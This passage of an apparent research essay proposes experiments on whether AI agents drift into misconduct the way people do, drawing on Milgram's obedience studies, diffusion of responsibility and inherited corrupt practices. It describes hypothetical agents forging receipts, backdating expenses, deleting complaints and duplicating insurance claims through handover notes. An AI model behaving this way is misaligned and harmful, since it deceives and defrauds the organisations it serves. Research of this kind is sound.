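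Consistency predicts that the meaning of the earlier acts will matter as well as their number. Correcting a date could be the act of an agent that does what colleagues ask, or of one that keeps accurate records. An experimenter could have the agent make the same corrections in two sets of sessions, with the employee thanking it for its helpfulness in one and its accuracy in the other. If the agent is continuing a character, praise for accuracy should make it less willing to forge the receipt than praise for helpfulness. If it is only repeating a pattern of granted requests, the kind of praise should make little difference. Jordan's harmless question already counts against the idea that agreeing to any request leads to agreeing to the next.

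A shifting standard should be visible in an agent's judgements as well as its actions. The experimenter could ask separate branches of the agent to rate the same 20 ledger entries against the firm's written rules, before and after a long session. If the later ratings are more lenient, the standard has shifted. If the ratings stay the same while the agent's conduct gets worse, the agent is breaking a rule it still applies correctly, and repeating the rule may do little good. The experimenter must discard the branches after they give their ratings, because answering the questions could change what the agent does next.

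Gilbert explained Milgram's results by the missing breakpoint. A test of this explanation would vary the size of the steps while keeping the number of earlier compliances fixed. Each agent's record could show four granted requests, ranging from a spelling correction to the backdated dinner. In one group, the requests appear in rising order of seriousness, so the request to forge a receipt is a small step up from the last one. In a second group, they appear in falling order, so the same request follows a spelling correction. Both records contain the same acts, and only the final step differs in size. If small steps matter, the first group should forge more receipts. A third group, with four spelling corrections, would show how much the more serious acts contribute.

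This design has two weaknesses. First, an agent that merely copied its most recent act would also forge more receipts after the rising series. Adding a group whose last act is an equally serious but unrelated breach, such as deleting a customer's complaint, would help to separate copying from an effect of the gradual rise. Second, an agent may refuse to backdate a dinner when that request comes first. The experimenter would then have to write the history, and the agent might recognise it as forged. The results would probably differ between models. Kimi-K2.5 always stopped before the last button in Pihlakas and Dagohoy's experiment, so it evidently treated some step in the series as a breakpoint.

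Deference to authority is hard to separate from following instructions, which companies train models to do. An agent that gives a shock when the experimenter tells it to might do the same for anyone. Researchers could have the same order come from a director, a trainee or an automated message, and state each time that the sender is entitled to give it. Any difference in compliance would then be due to rank rather than legitimacy. They could also repeat the version of Milgram's experiment in which the teachers chose the shock level themselves, since an agent that raised the voltage without orders would have a problem other than obedience.

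Shifted responsibility requires less of a human mind than most of the other mechanisms. An agent only has to treat the safety of the whole task as outside its assignment. The sepsis teams differed from single agents in many ways besides responsibility, including how much each agent could see. A better test of responsibility alone would give one agent the same files and the same piece of work every time, and vary only whether its instructions say that a colleague will check the final result. People tend to do less when they think others will step in. An agent may too, but that would be reasonable if the colleague were real and competent, so the experiment should also measure whether the agent raises its concerns with the colleague.

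Embarrassment in the human sense needs a self that other people can think badly of. Training a model to be agreeable could still make it less likely to contradict a user, much as embarrassment does in people. Milgram's teachers obeyed far less when they could stop without a confrontation. The equivalent for an agent would be a command that ends the task without a message to the user. Offering the command also reminds the agent that it can stop, so a comparison group should get the same reminder but have to explain its refusal in the chat. If agents stop more often when they can do it silently, then having to confront the user keeps some of them from stopping, whether or not they feel anything like embarrassment.

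Emotional dulling seems to require feelings, but Garrett and colleagues measured a brain response that shrank as people's lies grew, not the feelings themselves. Researchers could look for the same relationship in a model by tracking an internal pattern associated with guilt or fear through a series of small breaches. The pattern would have to fade more for breaches than for equally repetitive harmless edits, because a network's response to any repeated text may change. The size of each drop would also have to predict the next breach, and artificially restoring the pattern should make the agent stop sooner.

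In Ashforth and Anand's account, newcomers take up corrupt practices partly because they want to belong. A new agent can inherit a practice without wanting anything, by reading the notes its predecessor left. Menon and colleagues' models, which drifted after taking over from an older model, show that this can happen across a single handover. A longer experiment could start with an agent instructed to submit every tenth claim twice, then delete the instruction and replace the agent repeatedly, with each agent writing notes for the next. Half of the chains could pass on only the procedure, and the other half could add the excuse that the insurer owes the money. If the practice lasts longer with the excuse, rationalisation helps sustain it in agents too. If it lasts just as long without the excuse, agents are more like the data-entry staff, who kept duplicating claims without ever hearing why.
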